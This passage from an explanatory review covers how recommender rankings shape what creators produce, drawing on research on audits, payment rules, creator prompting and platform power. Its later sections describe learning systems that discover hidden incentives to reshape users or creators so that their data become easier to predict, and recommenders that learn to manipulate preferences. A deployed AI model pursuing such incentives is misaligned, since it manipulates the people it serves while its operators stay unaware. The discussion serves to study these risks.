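| Uses AI to cut costs to 0.1, keeps 3 times the weight | 75% | 67% |

In the first row, the human leaves when a second AI rival enters. Against very many rivals, a human creator stays only if viewers' preference for their work is larger than the rivals' cost advantage. Creators can meet that condition by specialising in something AI does badly, or by using AI without losing what their viewers liked. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out followers, reputation and the pleasure of making things, all of which would help human creators stay.

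### Can a recommender still find the good items?

Recommenders learn about a new item by showing it to a few people, and more uploads mean fewer trial viewers for each. Zou and Xu built a toy model of this problem in which every new item first goes to 100 viewers. Those that do well move to a pool of 500 and then one of 2,500. The total number of trial views in each pool is fixed. At the start, 5% of new items are good.

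If new uploads triple while the number of good items stays the same, the top pool still consists almost entirely of good items. With ten times as many uploads, only about 12% of the top pool is good, and with a hundred times as many, about 0.1%. If the extra items do just well enough in trials to pass, tripling uploads reduces the share of good items in the top pool to about 7%.

The model's parameters are illustrative. When Zou and Xu varied them one at a time, good items fell below half of the top pool at anywhere from about 3 to 40 times the original number of uploads. The model also assumes that a platform knows nothing about an item before its trial. Real platforms can use the creator's record and the item's similarity to earlier ones, which should let them handle more uploads.

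Measured growth in uploads is still below these levels. If human output hasn't changed, an AI share of 30% means total uploads have grown to about 1.4 times what they were, and a share of 50%, as on Deezer's busiest days, means they have doubled. The steady viewing on the Chinese platform therefore fits the toy model, but doesn't test its prediction of a collapse.

### Rules against mass production

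YouTube allows AI-generated videos but doesn't let channels earn money from repetitive or mass-produced ones, which it says have never been eligible. In July 2026 it renamed the rule "Generic or Repetitive Content". Tubefilter reports that this was a clarification, not a new policy. The guidance now covers repetitive AI videos, emotionally manipulative content and AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026).

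By June 2026, YouTube had also terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Creators who don't show their faces in their videos complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. A platform that judges videos by how mass-produced they look may penalize people who make low-budget videos along with the AI videos that copy their style.

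Music services have gone further. Tidal banned AI music in November 2026, according to *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (Stereogum, 2026). *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in December YouTube began excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its subscription payouts, so that more of the money goes to human artists. These tracks can still earn advertising revenue, according to *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026).

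Withholding payment discourages people who upload for money, but does little to deter those who want influence or followers. Leaving tracks out of recommendations, as Deezer does, takes away exposure but may not stop fraud. A rule that covers only "fully AI" tracks gives uploaders a reason to add a small human contribution, such as a few sung lines.

### When the platform makes the items itself

Platforms also supply many of the AI tools creators use. More than a million channels a day used YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025, according to Android Central's *YouTube will help creators use AI in 2026*. A platform can therefore influence what creators make by making some kinds of content easier to produce, as well as by ranking some kinds higher.

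The operator's next step would be to generate items itself, without outside creators. It could train the generator directly on its ranking objective, using clicks and viewing time from millions of real people. El and Zou trained their models in a similar way, but on simulated votes. The operator would also keep the share of advertising revenue that now goes to creators, which Zou and Xu put at 55% for long videos on YouTube.

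Replacing creators with AI would remove some of the resistance to making what the ranking rewards. BuzzFeed's staff disliked making bad content even when it did well, and American news organisations kept posting news after Facebook users largely stopped reacting to it. A generator trained only on engagement would have no such scruples or habits unless its developers built in limits. It could also adapt as fast as the operator could retrain it.

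However, the operator would find the supply effect easier to measure. In an A/B test of different rankings, it could give each group of users a separate generator trained only on that group's reactions, so each ranking would produce its own catalogue. If human creators remained on the platform, the test would still not measure how they responded when the operator's items reduced their exposure.

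## Can a platform foresee the effect and steer it?

A platform can ignore the supply effect, predict it, or choose a ranking to produce it. In an example by Boutilier and colleagues, the second of two creators leaves for lack of users. A platform that ignores the effect learns of the loss only when it happens. One that predicts the effect would know before launch, but might still accept the loss. One that steers would redirect one user to the second creator so that both creators stay. The three users who prefer the second creator would then gain a lot, while the redirected user and the first creator would lose a little.

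A platform needs a model of how creators respond in order to predict the effect, and steering it also requires deciding whose losses are acceptable.

### Computing the equilibrium before launch

Because ordinary A/B tests miss most of creators' response, Hron and colleagues propose a pre-deployment audit. The platform computes what creators would make in equilibrium under a planned ranking and checks whether it wants that content. The audit has four steps:

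1. Train the planned recommender on past data, which gives a vector of tastes for each user.
2. Choose a model of what creators want and can do. Hron and colleagues use their exposure game, where creators care only about exposure.
3. Let simulated creators keep making small changes that raise their own exposure until their items stop moving.
4. Compare the resulting items with the catalogue from before creators adapted.

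The third step finds a local equilibrium, where no creator gains from a small change, though a large one might still help. This step also needs some randomness in the ranking, because when the top item gets all the exposure, the only method Hron and colleagues know for finding an equilibrium can take too long to be practical.

They tried the audit on ratings from 943 MovieLens users and listening data from 13,698 LastFM users. They varied the temperature, the number of creators, the number of features in each vector and the method for fitting the vectors. As their theory predicts, more exploration made the simulated content more uniform.

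The audit also found an effect the theory doesn't cover. On MovieLens, where 71% of users are men, creators' items suited men better than women, and the gap was larger when the recommender used 50 features instead of 3. On LastFM, using more features rewarded music that was more typical of male artists, so women would have had to change more to suit the algorithm. Hron and colleagues suggest that a more detailed model lets creators target narrower groups, and that training for low average error favours the majority. Engineers usually choose the number of features with accuracy and computing costs in mind, so an audit could help catch side effects like this.

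These results describe the recommender's predictions of how well items suit men and women, which may differ from what those users like. The fitting method that was less balanced on MovieLens was not the one that most favoured men on LastFM. The audit shows that the choice of method can matter, but it doesn't identify a safe method.

### When could a platform trust an audit?

Nobody has checked these predictions against what real creators did. Hron and colleagues say that academics' lack of access to platforms makes such tests difficult, and they warn against treating the predictions as definitive. A platform could run the test itself by choosing a past ranking change, using the audit to predict its effect from earlier data alone, and comparing the prediction with what creators then posted.

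The effect of Facebook's 2018 change would be hard for an audit to predict. To foresee that political parties would post more attacks, the audit would need features that capture hostility and a model in which attacks take little effort to write. Vectors trained on film ratings have no such features. The exposure game also assumes that all creators have the same skills and that the total amount of attention is fixed, and it leaves out views from followers. A platform could estimate some of these missing quantities from its own records.

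Running the audit with several models of creators would also make sense. Exploration's effect has the same direction in the exposure game and in Acharya and colleagues' engagement game, but its size differs, so an audit based on either model alone could get the size badly wrong.

Yao and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, offer their model of how often creators post as another audit tool. They used it to search for the amount of exploration for each user that would maximize a combined score of user satisfaction and posting, with each post counted as half a unit of satisfaction. The settings they found scored more than 20% higher than nearly exact matching. Most of the gain came from exploring more with everyone, and adjusting the amount for each user, with less for picky ones, did only slightly better than using one setting for all. The 20% figure isn't a forecast, because the simulated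 creators respond too strongly to exposure and the score treats every extra post as a benefit.

Even a rough audit could give a platform a list of things to watch for after launch. But Hron and colleagues point out that creators could use the same calculation to work out how to game the ranking.

### Worse matches that lead to better content

A platform can steer creators through biased recommendation, which means showing some users content that isn't their best match. Qian and Jain (2024), in *Digital Content Creation*, model a platform that shares advertising revenue with creators. They find that the platform can profit from this bias because it gives creators a reason to make better content.

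An invented example shows one way this can work. Suppose a platform has 50 comedy fans, 50 drama fans, and one creator for each genre. A creator earns 1 per viewer and can spend 15 to make a better video. If the platform always matches fans to their genre, each creator gets 50 viewers either way, so neither spends the money. Now suppose the platform promises that a creator whose video is better than the rival's will also get 20 of the rival's viewers. A creator who improves alone earns 70 − 15 = 55 instead of 50. If the rival has improved, a creator earns 50 − 15 = 35 by improving too, and only 30 otherwise. Both therefore improve, and because neither video is then better than the other, the platform doesn't have to mismatch any viewers.

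In this example, viewers get better videos, but each creator ends up with 35 instead of 50. Qian and Jain find that the platform, viewers and creators can all gain, though presumably only if better content brings in more revenue. They also find that viewers may be worse off when they know more and rely less on recommendations, probably because the platform can redirect fewer of them.

### Who gets subsidised attention, and who gets none?

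Chen and colleagues work out which creators an advertising-funded platform would support with what they call an attention subsidy. In their model, every item or advert takes some of the viewer's attention, and viewers enjoy only items in their favourite category. The platform sometimes recommends an item that is worth less to the viewer than the attention it takes. This is a subsidy because the viewer's attention encourages the creator to work harder for other people.

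Suppose a platform has 400 viewers, of whom 100 like cookery. Watching a cookery video costs anyone 1 unit, and cookery fans get back a benefit equal to its quality. Quality is the creator's ability multiplied by their effort, and effort is the square root of their audience. If the platform knows everyone's ability and tastes, Chen and colleagues' formulas give these results:

| Creator's ability | Cookery fans reached | Other viewers reached | Quality |
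|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.11 | 100 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 125 | 4.5 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 300 | 8.0 |

The first two creators have almost the same ability, but one gets every cookery fan and the other gets nobody. Even with all 100 fans, the weaker creator would produce work with a quality of only 0.9, which is too low to be worth the fans' attention. A smaller audience would reduce the creator's effort and lower the quality further. Chen and colleagues call this sudden drop in audience an attention cliff.

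The third creator also reaches 125 people who don't like cookery, who lose 125 units of benefit in total. The larger audience raises quality from 3.0 to 4.5, which gives the cookery fans another 150 units. Total benefit therefore rises by 25 units, which the platform can turn into revenue by showing more adverts.

When the platform has all this information, it captures the entire gain. It adds adverts and demands effort from creators until neither viewers nor creators are better off than if they left. The recommendations are still the ones that would be best for viewers on a platform without adverts, so an unwanted recommendation doesn't prove that a platform is acting against its viewers as a group.

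In practice, a platform doesn't know exactly how able each creator is or how much each viewer values quality, so able creators and the viewers who care most about quality keep some of the gain. But because the platform can't turn all of viewers' enjoyment into advertising revenue, it invests less in creators than would be best for viewers. Chen and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions, the platform cuts off more creators than the viewer-optimal rule would, gives no creator more exposure, and produces no higher average quality in any category.

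Fans of niche subjects are among the likely losers. Suppose the most able creator in a category has an ability of 0.4, and the value viewers place on quality is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2. With the other numbers unchanged, the category needs just over 6 interested viewers to survive under the viewer-optimal rule, but about 10 on the ad-funded platform.

How well this kind of steering works depends on how strongly creators respond. In the cookery example, doubling a creator's audience raises effort by 41%. In the experiment on small video creators, doubling exposure raised uploads by about 3%. If effort responded that weakly, showing a video to even one uninterested person would be worthwhile only if the video were worth about 23 times the attention it takes. Boosted creators in the experiment also put more effort into making their videos, so the figure for uploads may understate their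 full response. Platforms therefore have good reason to measure the response before they show people things they don't want.

Chen and colleagues also consider paying creators directly. If creators gain less and less from extra exposure, the platform rewards most creators with exposure alone and adds cash only for the most able, whose exposure it then holds fixed. When adverts become more profitable, the platform replaces some exposure with cash, so viewers see fewer unwanted items. Exposure will probably still matter a great deal, since Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that sponsorship will make up 59% of American creators' revenue in 2026 and platform payments 24%.

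### Learning rules that reward effort

A recommender that learns too slowly can also discourage effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* studies creators who post new items in every round. The platform must choose whom to recommend before it has any feedback on the new items, so it relies on each creator's record. Good work therefore leads to more recommendations only in later rounds.

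One standard learning algorithm, Hedge, gives each creator a chance of being recommended proportional to

exp(learning rate × total of the creator's past scores)

Engineers usually make the learning rate smaller over time, which works well if the quality of the options doesn't depend on the algorithm. But a low rate also means that one good item barely affects a creator's future chances. In Hu and colleagues' model, an item of quality q costs qᶜ to make and raises the creator's chance in each later round by at most ηq, where η is the learning rate. If creators value a recommendation in the next round at d times one today, where d is less than 1, quality in equilibrium can't exceed

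(η × d/(1 − d)) to the power 1/(c − 1).

Suppose d is 0.9, c is 2 and the learning rate is one divided by the square root of the round number. Quality is then at most 0.9 in round 100, 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round 1,000,000, on a scale where an item of quality 1 costs as much to make as one recommendation earns. Hu and colleagues proved a similar result for algorithms that get feedback only on the items they recommend.

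The proposed solution is to punish creators for low quality, an idea from content moderation. With a modified version of Hedge, effort no longer fades over time. Its level is roughly (1/P) to the power 1/c, where P is the number of creators. With 10 creators and c = 2, that is about 0.3. Creators can sustain little more than this, because each gets roughly a tenth of the recommendations and an item of quality 0.3 takes effort worth about a tenth of a recommendation. A more elaborate version also accounts for users' different tastes and encourages creators to specialise.

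The problem is probably smaller on platforms that test each new item on a few viewers before showing it widely, because a good item can then succeed on its own merits. The solution also depends on measuring quality correctly. If a platform measured quality by engagement and punished low scores, creators could avoid punishment by using tricks to raise engagement. Mistakes would also harm newcomers, whose records are short.

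### Paying less when a topic is crowded

Platforms usually pay creators more for items that attract more views or satisfy users better. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that this practice can leave many users with nothing.

Suppose a platform has 10 creators and 20 users. Eleven users want football, and the other nine each want a different hobby. The platform shows each user one item on their subject, if there is one, and pays creators the same amount per view. If all 10 creators cover football, each gets 1.1 views on average. Switching to a hobby would bring only one view, so nobody switches and nine users get nothing. If one creator covered football and the others each covered a different hobby, all 20 users would get something they wanted.

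The payment rule causes this outcome because total pay never falls when another creator makes a well-matched item, even if users already have plenty. Yao and colleagues proved that, in a large version of the example, every rule that has this property and meets some basic fairness conditions achieves at most about K/(K + 1) of the best possible total welfare, where K is the number of top items users attend to. When K is 1, that is half. The example deliberately makes the hobbies tiny. If each hobby had two fans, five of the ten creators would leave football.

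Yao and colleagues propose "backward" rewards, which depend on a creator's own score and the scores of those ranked below. In the simplest version, the top creator for each user earns the difference between their score and the runner-up's. The first football creator now earns 11. If a second makes an equally good football item, both earn nothing, so the second earns more by covering a hobby instead. As a result, the ten creators spread out over the ten subjects. The Shapley mediator, which sometimes shows a user nothing, belongs to the same family of rules.

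If the platform knows how much attention users give to each position, it can set these rewards so that a creator's gain from any change equals the change in total welfare. Each profitable change by a single creator then raises total welfare. Creators may still settle on an arrangement that only a coordinated change by several of them would improve.

A practical weakness of this rule is that a copycat can destroy the income of the person they copy. The copycat earns nothing either, so this matters less if copying takes effort. But AI tools make copying almost effortless, and a rival might do it out of spite or to drive the original creator away. To use the rule safely, a platform would need to distinguish the original from the copy.

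### Asking for what is missing

Creators may also fail to fill gaps because they don't know about them. A recommender can estimate demand for items that don't exist yet, while creators mostly see how their own audience responds. In *Content Prompting*, Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier (2023) propose that a platform suggest a new kind of item to a creator and promise a minimum audience for it.

Suppose a creator makes snorkelling videos for 100 viewers and expects 60 for scuba diving, when the true figure is 150. Left alone, this creator never tries scuba diving. If the platform promises 150 viewers, the creator's new estimate is

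(1 − trust) × own estimate + trust × promised audience

If the creator's trust is 0.3, the estimate rises to 87 and the creator stays with snorkelling, but if trust is 0.5, it rises to 105 and the creator switches to scuba. The platform can build trust beforehand by promising the creator the audience they already get and then delivering it. Once the creator has seen the real demand for scuba videos, the platform doesn't need to prompt them again.

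Coordinating several creators is harder. If two creators are each better at the other's subject, asking them to switch one at a time leaves a subject uncovered until the second one moves. Prasad and colleagues wrote an optimisation program to plan such moves and tested it with 5 or 10 simulated creators. They first measured how much users gained when the platform adapted its recommendations as creators changed, and then how much more they gained when it also prompted creators.

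| Simulated users | Possible kinds of content | Gain from adapting recommendations | Further gain from prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 10 | 24.5% | 5.8% |
| Invented | 20 | 18.2% | 10.7% |
| Based on MovieLens | 10 | 25.2% | 3.3% |
| Based on MovieLens | 20 | 61.8% | 3.5% |

Adapting the recommendations helped more than prompting in all four cases. The planning method also can't handle a real platform yet. With 50 kinds of content, 10 creators and 100 users, it found no workable plan in 12 hours.

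The simulated creators don't try to outwit the platform, but real ones might. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a creator who refuses a prompt in the hope that the platform will ask a rival to move instead. They also note that telling creators about unmet demand could reveal users' personal data or a competitor's plans, so a platform may have to share only a predicted total audience.

### What platforms have tried

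Some platforms have tested or used exposure to influence creators. When Instagram's recommender sent more traffic to chosen groups of creators, more of them were active each day and they posted more, according to Yao and colleagues' paper with Meta. LinkedIn tested a ranking meant to get creators more feedback and found that they became more active. Deezer excludes AI tracks from recommendations, and YouTube has decided to exclude them from subscription payouts. These policies also change what creators have reason to make, although both companies wrote rules for a category of content and did not compute an equilibrium.

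The more elaborate proposals have less evidence to support them. Researchers have tested the audits, backward rewards and prompts in simulations, and the argument for punishing low quality relies on mathematical proofs. None of these papers reports a trial on a live platform. Prasad and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, wrote in 2023 that platforms rarely help creators develop new content.

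### Power over speech

A platform that can steer what creators make could discourage opinions it dislikes by ranking posts so that expressing those opinions isn't worth the effort. This would be harder to detect than deleting posts, which authors can notice and complain about, because the discouraged posts would never be written. A creator who gets far less attention than others may not be able to tell whether the cause was their ability or their views.

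Prompts carry less of this risk than penalties for low quality, because a creator can read a prompt, refuse it and show it to a journalist. A penalty requires someone to define quality, and a standard that suits cookery videos could bury amateur footage of a protest.

The usual reply is that a platform influences creators whether or not it studies the effect. Facebook's 2018 formula made politics more negative in several countries, if the political parties that spoke to its researchers were right, although nobody at the company intended this. Boutilier and colleagues argue that explicit design makes a platform state which trade-offs it accepts "rather than leaving them to chance", though they don't discuss speech specifically.

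That is a good argument for predicting the effect, but a weaker one for steering it. Facebook could have audited its formula, published the results and then decided whether to launch the formula, without trying to favour any kind of post. Prediction is also risky, because a company that knows which setting discourages political criticism can choose it on purpose. An unexamined ranking may do a lot of damage, but nobody is using it to target particular critics.

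The risk also depends on the subject and on who sets the goal. Boutilier and colleagues note that a platform has its own interests, which may conflict with its role as designer of the system. They also suggest that it may not matter if people split into groups that listen to different music, but that such a split matters more on important civic issues. A platform therefore needs little outside supervision when it asks for more scuba videos, but if it wants to change what people write about an election, it should at least have to publish its goal and let outsiders check the effect.

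## Does choosing among existing items still give an optimizer broad reach?

A recommender only puts existing posts in order, but its ranking can change what people write about an election. Whether its influence is narrow or broad depends partly on what we count as its possible actions.

On the narrow view, the possible actions are the items in the catalogue. If C is the catalogue and the recommender shows one item at a time, its choice a must satisfy

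a ∈ C

which means that a is one of the items in C. A music service with a million songs has a million possible actions, and none of them is a new song. Better training can improve the choice, but it can't add to the options.

On the wide view, the recommender's earlier choices helped to produce those options. Dean and colleagues describe interacting systems with rules for how each one changes over time, and similar notation works for a catalogue:

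aₜ ∈ Cₜ

Cₜ₊₁ = F(Cₜ, πₜ, wₜ)

Here Cₜ is the catalogue in round t, πₜ is the ranking the platform uses in that round, and wₜ is everything else that affects creators, such as elections and fashions. F describes how creators respond. The top line is the narrow view, which stays true in every round. The bottom line adds that the ranking in one round affects the options in the next.

A system's reach is the range of outcomes it can bring about, counting other people's responses to its choices. On the narrow view, a recommender can reach only the items already in the catalogue C, while on the wide view it can reach any catalogue that some sequence of rankings would lead creators to make.

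In Immorlica and colleagues' model of clickbait, creators make their items with the platform's final choice in mind. Someone who looked only at that choice would see a few finished items and miss its influence on how they were made.

If creators ignored the ranking, πₜ would drop out of F and the two views would agree. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly creators respond and whether their responses add up from round to round.

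### What breeders achieve by choosing

Dog breeders can only choose among the dogs they have, but over many generations their choices turned the descendants of wolves into dachshunds. Geneticists describe this kind of change with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. R, the response, is how far the population's average moves in one generation. The heritability h² is the fraction of the gap that passes to the next generation, as *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* explains. For creators, we can replace heritability with the fidelity of copying, which is the share of successful items' advantage that the next round of items keeps.

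Suppose a platform rewards the most hostile 10% of posts, and hostility follows a bell curve. Those posts then average 1.755 standard deviations above the overall mean, according to a table in lecture notes from the University of Washington (2020). If the fidelity of copying is 0.3, a figure invented for this example, each round makes the average post 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53, standard deviations more hostile.

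| | Average post | Average rewarded post |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.8 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| After 4 rounds | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| After 6 rounds | 3.2 | 4.9 |

After six rounds, the typical post is more hostile than over 99.9% of posts were at the start, and the rewarded posts are more hostile still. The most hostile post in an original catalogue of 10,000 would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the original average. The average rewarded post reaches that level after four rounds and is well past it after six, which the narrow view would rule out.

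The illustration assumes a great deal:

- Hostility follows a bell curve. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, warns that the equation relies strongly on a bell curve in the parents' genes, which nobody can observe directly.
- The fidelity of copying stays at 0.3.
- Posts stay as varied as they were at the start.
- The platform rewards the same trait in every round.
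- Creators learn only from rewarded posts and have no tendencies of their own.
- Posts can always become more hostile.

The choice between the two views depends most on the assumption about variety. If every creator copied a rewarded post exactly, average hostility would rise by 1.755 standard deviations in one round, but the spread would shrink to about 41% of its original size. No post would ever be more hostile than the most hostile one in the original catalogue, so the narrow view's limit would hold. The ranking can push hostility past that limit only if creators copy loosely enough to produce something new.

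But copies that differ too much from the original lose what made it successful. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012), a program blended and randomly altered short audio loops, and 6,931 people rated the results. The loops quickly turned into music, with more pleasant chords and rhythms, although the listeners never composed anything. Progress slowed later in the 2,513 generations, mostly because the loops were copied less faithfully. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* gives two likely reasons. Blending two loops could separate features that worked well together, and random changes may easily spoil pleasing music.

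This is good evidence that choosing alone can lead to things that weren't in the original set. It also suggests that copying may become less accurate as the items become more refined. In plant breeding, too, real gains are always smaller than predicted ones, according to *Selection Response* (2021), a course from Iowa State University. The figure of 3.2 standard deviations is therefore optimistic even if 0.3 is the right starting point.

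### Creators change what they copy

The program in the music experiment had no taste of its own, but human creators do. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that people usually transform what they copy, often in a consistent direction. Nettle separates this from selection with the Price equation:

w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as the complexity of someone's songs, and w is how much influence that person has on the next generation of singers. The left side is average influence times the change in the average trait. The covariance on the right is the effect of selection, which is positive if people with more complex songs have more influence. The last term is the change people make as they copy.

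In one of Nettle's simulations, each generation of 1,000 singers learned from the previous one. Singers with complex songs had prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. Over 20 generations, the songs became simpler even though selection favoured complexity. The same could happen on a platform that rewarded careful essays if creators copied them in a hurry.

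Nettle also produced almost identical declines in complexity with selection alone and with copying errors alone. So a catalogue's becoming angrier doesn't by itself show that the ranking caused the change.

We can add creators' own tendencies to the breeder illustration. Suppose that in each round creators drift a fifth of the way back to what they would make without the ranking. If m is the average post's distance from that point, the change per round is

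0.53 − 0.2 × m

The average then reaches about 1.9 standard deviations after six rounds and levels off near 2.6. If creators drift halfway back each round, it levels off near 1.1. The narrow view is a fair approximation in that case, because the average rewarded post is only about as hostile as the more extreme posts in the original catalogue.

### Measuring a platform's power over creators

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a platform can change the people who use it. To apply it to creators, describe each creator u's content with numbers z(u), such as average video length or the share of hostile posts. For each ranking f that the platform could adopt, let z_f(u) be what the creator would make under it. Performative power is then

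P = the maximum over f of: average over creators of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Suppose a platform has three creators and two alternative rankings, and we measure the share of each creator's posts that are hostile.

| | Now | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Creator 2 | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Creator 3 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Average change, in either direction | | 16.7 points | 11.7 points |

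The platform's performative power over hostility is 16.7 percentage points, because ranking A produces the larger change. If researchers could measure only ranking B, they would know the power was at least 11.7 points. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out, so a high figure means the platform can change what creators make, but not necessarily in the way it wants.

The measure also does not itself measure harm. Researchers could study the burden on creators by defining distance as the effort creators need to adapt, but they would need a distance that reflects harm to viewers to study the effect on viewers.

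In Hardt and colleagues' model, people adapt only if the gain covers the cost. Suppose promotion on a platform is worth $100 a month to a creator who could earn $70 elsewhere. The creator will spend up to $30 on adapting. If each minute added to or cut from their usual video length costs $10, no ranking can move them more than 3 minutes from that length. Switching from one ranking to another can therefore change their video length by at most 6 minutes, from 3 minutes below the usual length to 3 minutes above it.

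Extra rounds make no difference in this model, because the penalty for changing style always depends on the distance from a creator's original style. In the breeder illustration, by contrast, each round starts where the last one ended. Small responses therefore add up only if creators' starting points move. An established newspaper may always find it hard to depart from its own style. But a newcomer who learns from the current feed may start from whatever is popular there, so over several years the catalogue could move further through new creators replacing old ones than through existing creators changing their style.

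Hardt and colleagues give one empirical figure, which is that viewers clicked on a search advert about 21% more often in the first position than in the second. They don't measure performative power over creators. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of related research, describes an experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down changed its traffic by up to 66%. With some assumptions about where visitors come from, the survey estimates that Google could influence about 30% of the traffic to a rival's shopping-comparison site. These figures show that position has a large effect on exposure, but they don't show how creators would respond.

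### What a user can reach

*Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) uses a different measure, based on users' influence over a recommender. It defines an item's reachability as the highest probability of being recommended that a user could give it by changing their ratings.

Suppose a recommender shows the top-scoring item 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 100 other items. If a user can move a jazz album to the top by rating other albums differently, the jazz album's reachability is 90%. If no set of ratings would move it to the top, its reachability is 0.1%. Low reachability can show that a user is stuck in one category, without any assumption about how the user will behave.

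Reachability takes the items as given. Curmei (2024) explains in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* that it makes sense to hold the films fixed because one person's ratings barely affect how a recommender represents a film. This assumption is reasonable for one user, but not for a ranking that applies to everyone. If a platform's ranking led creators to stop making documentaries, every user could still be able to reach every film in its catalogue. An audit of reachability would not detect the loss, because the missing documentaries would not be in the catalogue.

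### Influence without a plan

A recommender can have broad reach without using it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that its developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It could score better by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. The paper models changes in users, but changes in what creators make also affect a recommender's data.

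"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour with enough training, and hidden if it wouldn't. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Even when the incentive is hidden, the behaviour can still happen by accident. An ordinary recommender that makes creators angrier may be an example.

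In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. For a recommender, cooperating could mean giving up some clicks today by promoting detailed tutorials, so that creators make a larger number of popular tutorials next month. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But if training rewards only the current round, the learner should defect, because the benefit of cooperating comes a round later.

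Ordinary learners did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Learners that happened to cooperate early were already benefiting from it when they were compared with the others, so the process kept them.

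A simpler method called Q-learning also failed in three of five runs, with learners cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Their current choice was usually the same as their previous one, so they credited it with benefits the previous choice had produced. A recommender could make the same mistake. If it has promoted tutorials for a year and creators have become good at making them, tutorials will look like a naturally strong category.

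The researchers also simulated a news recommender that could change its users' interests and drive some users away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The researchers built these changes into the simulation, so it shows only that a training method can increase them. The increase appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

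### When would a ranking exploit creators' responses?

Platforms also compare many versions of a ranking, keep the ones that perform best and modify them. This may favour rankings that change creators in profitable ways, depending on what each comparison includes.

An ordinary A/B test gives neither ranking an advantage from changing what creators make, because both rankings draw on the same catalogue. The test therefore can't detect this effect, but it also gives a ranking little chance to evolve to exploit it. Context swapping, a safeguard proposed by Krueger and colleagues, works similarly. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so the next learner to arrive benefits from what the last one did. Context swapping worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

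A platform would lose this protection if it launched different rankings in different countries and kept whichever had the most engagement after a year. Countries with different languages have largely separate creators, so the results would reflect what each ranking had led creators to make. If angrier posts brought more engagement, the platform could choose a ranking because it led creators to make angrier posts, without anyone knowing this was the reason.

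| How the platform develops its ranking | Can the process learn to exploit creators' responses? |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next click from past data | Not usually |
| Short A/B tests with a shared catalogue | Hardly at all |
| Year-long comparisons of separate countries | Yes, by keeping the winners |
| Training in a simulator with fixed content | No |
| Training on a live platform for long-term engagement | Yes, if it can detect slow responses |

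Training for long-term engagement most directly rewards a recommender for exploiting creators, but the recommender would have difficulty learning how. Creators respond slowly and for many reasons, and a platform that uses one ranking for everybody can observe only one result at a time. A simulator that included creators would speed up the learning. It would also help engineers foresee the supply effect, but it could make the recommender more manipulative. Dean and colleagues describe this risk for viewers. If a simulator includes viewers' reactions, a recommender may learn to manipulate their preferences.

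How much a platform could gain by planning depends on its reach. Hardt and colleagues compare a model trained on existing data with the best possible model for a company that takes people's responses into account. They proved that

extra loss from ignoring responses ≤ 4 × L × P

where P is performative power and L is how sharply the company's loss can change as the data change. A company with almost no power can treat its data as given, much as a small farm treats the price of wheat. One with a lot of power may gain by changing the data, and a system that it trains for long enough on the right reward could discover this by itself.

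### Can so little information steer anyone?

Exposure gives creators much less information than an instruction would. When a post reaches a hundred thousand people, its author still has to guess why. If a platform promotes one post in ten, learning whether yours was promoted provides at most 0.47 bits of information on average. Someone who posts weekly would get at most about 24 bits a year, roughly as much as five random letters. View counts provide more information than a yes or no, but they are very noisy.

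But a promoted post also gives every other creator a full example of a successful format, so the platform doesn't need to describe one. In Goren and Tennenholtz's classroom competitions, students picked up the unusual wording of a planted document just from seeing that document ranked first. Creators also already know how to write a post or edit a video, so they supply most of the detail themselves.

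The objection still holds for precise targets. A ranking can favour broad traits such as tone, length and format, which vary widely across existing posts. It would be a very poor way to get somebody to write a particular sentence or design a particular machine, because almost nothing in the catalogue would be close enough to reward.

### Creators' aims and other outlets

Many creators care about things other than exposure, and some can take their work elsewhere. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a platform has no influence over a creator who could do equally well elsewhere. When two platforms are perfect substitutes and compete for participants, each has zero performative power in equilibrium.

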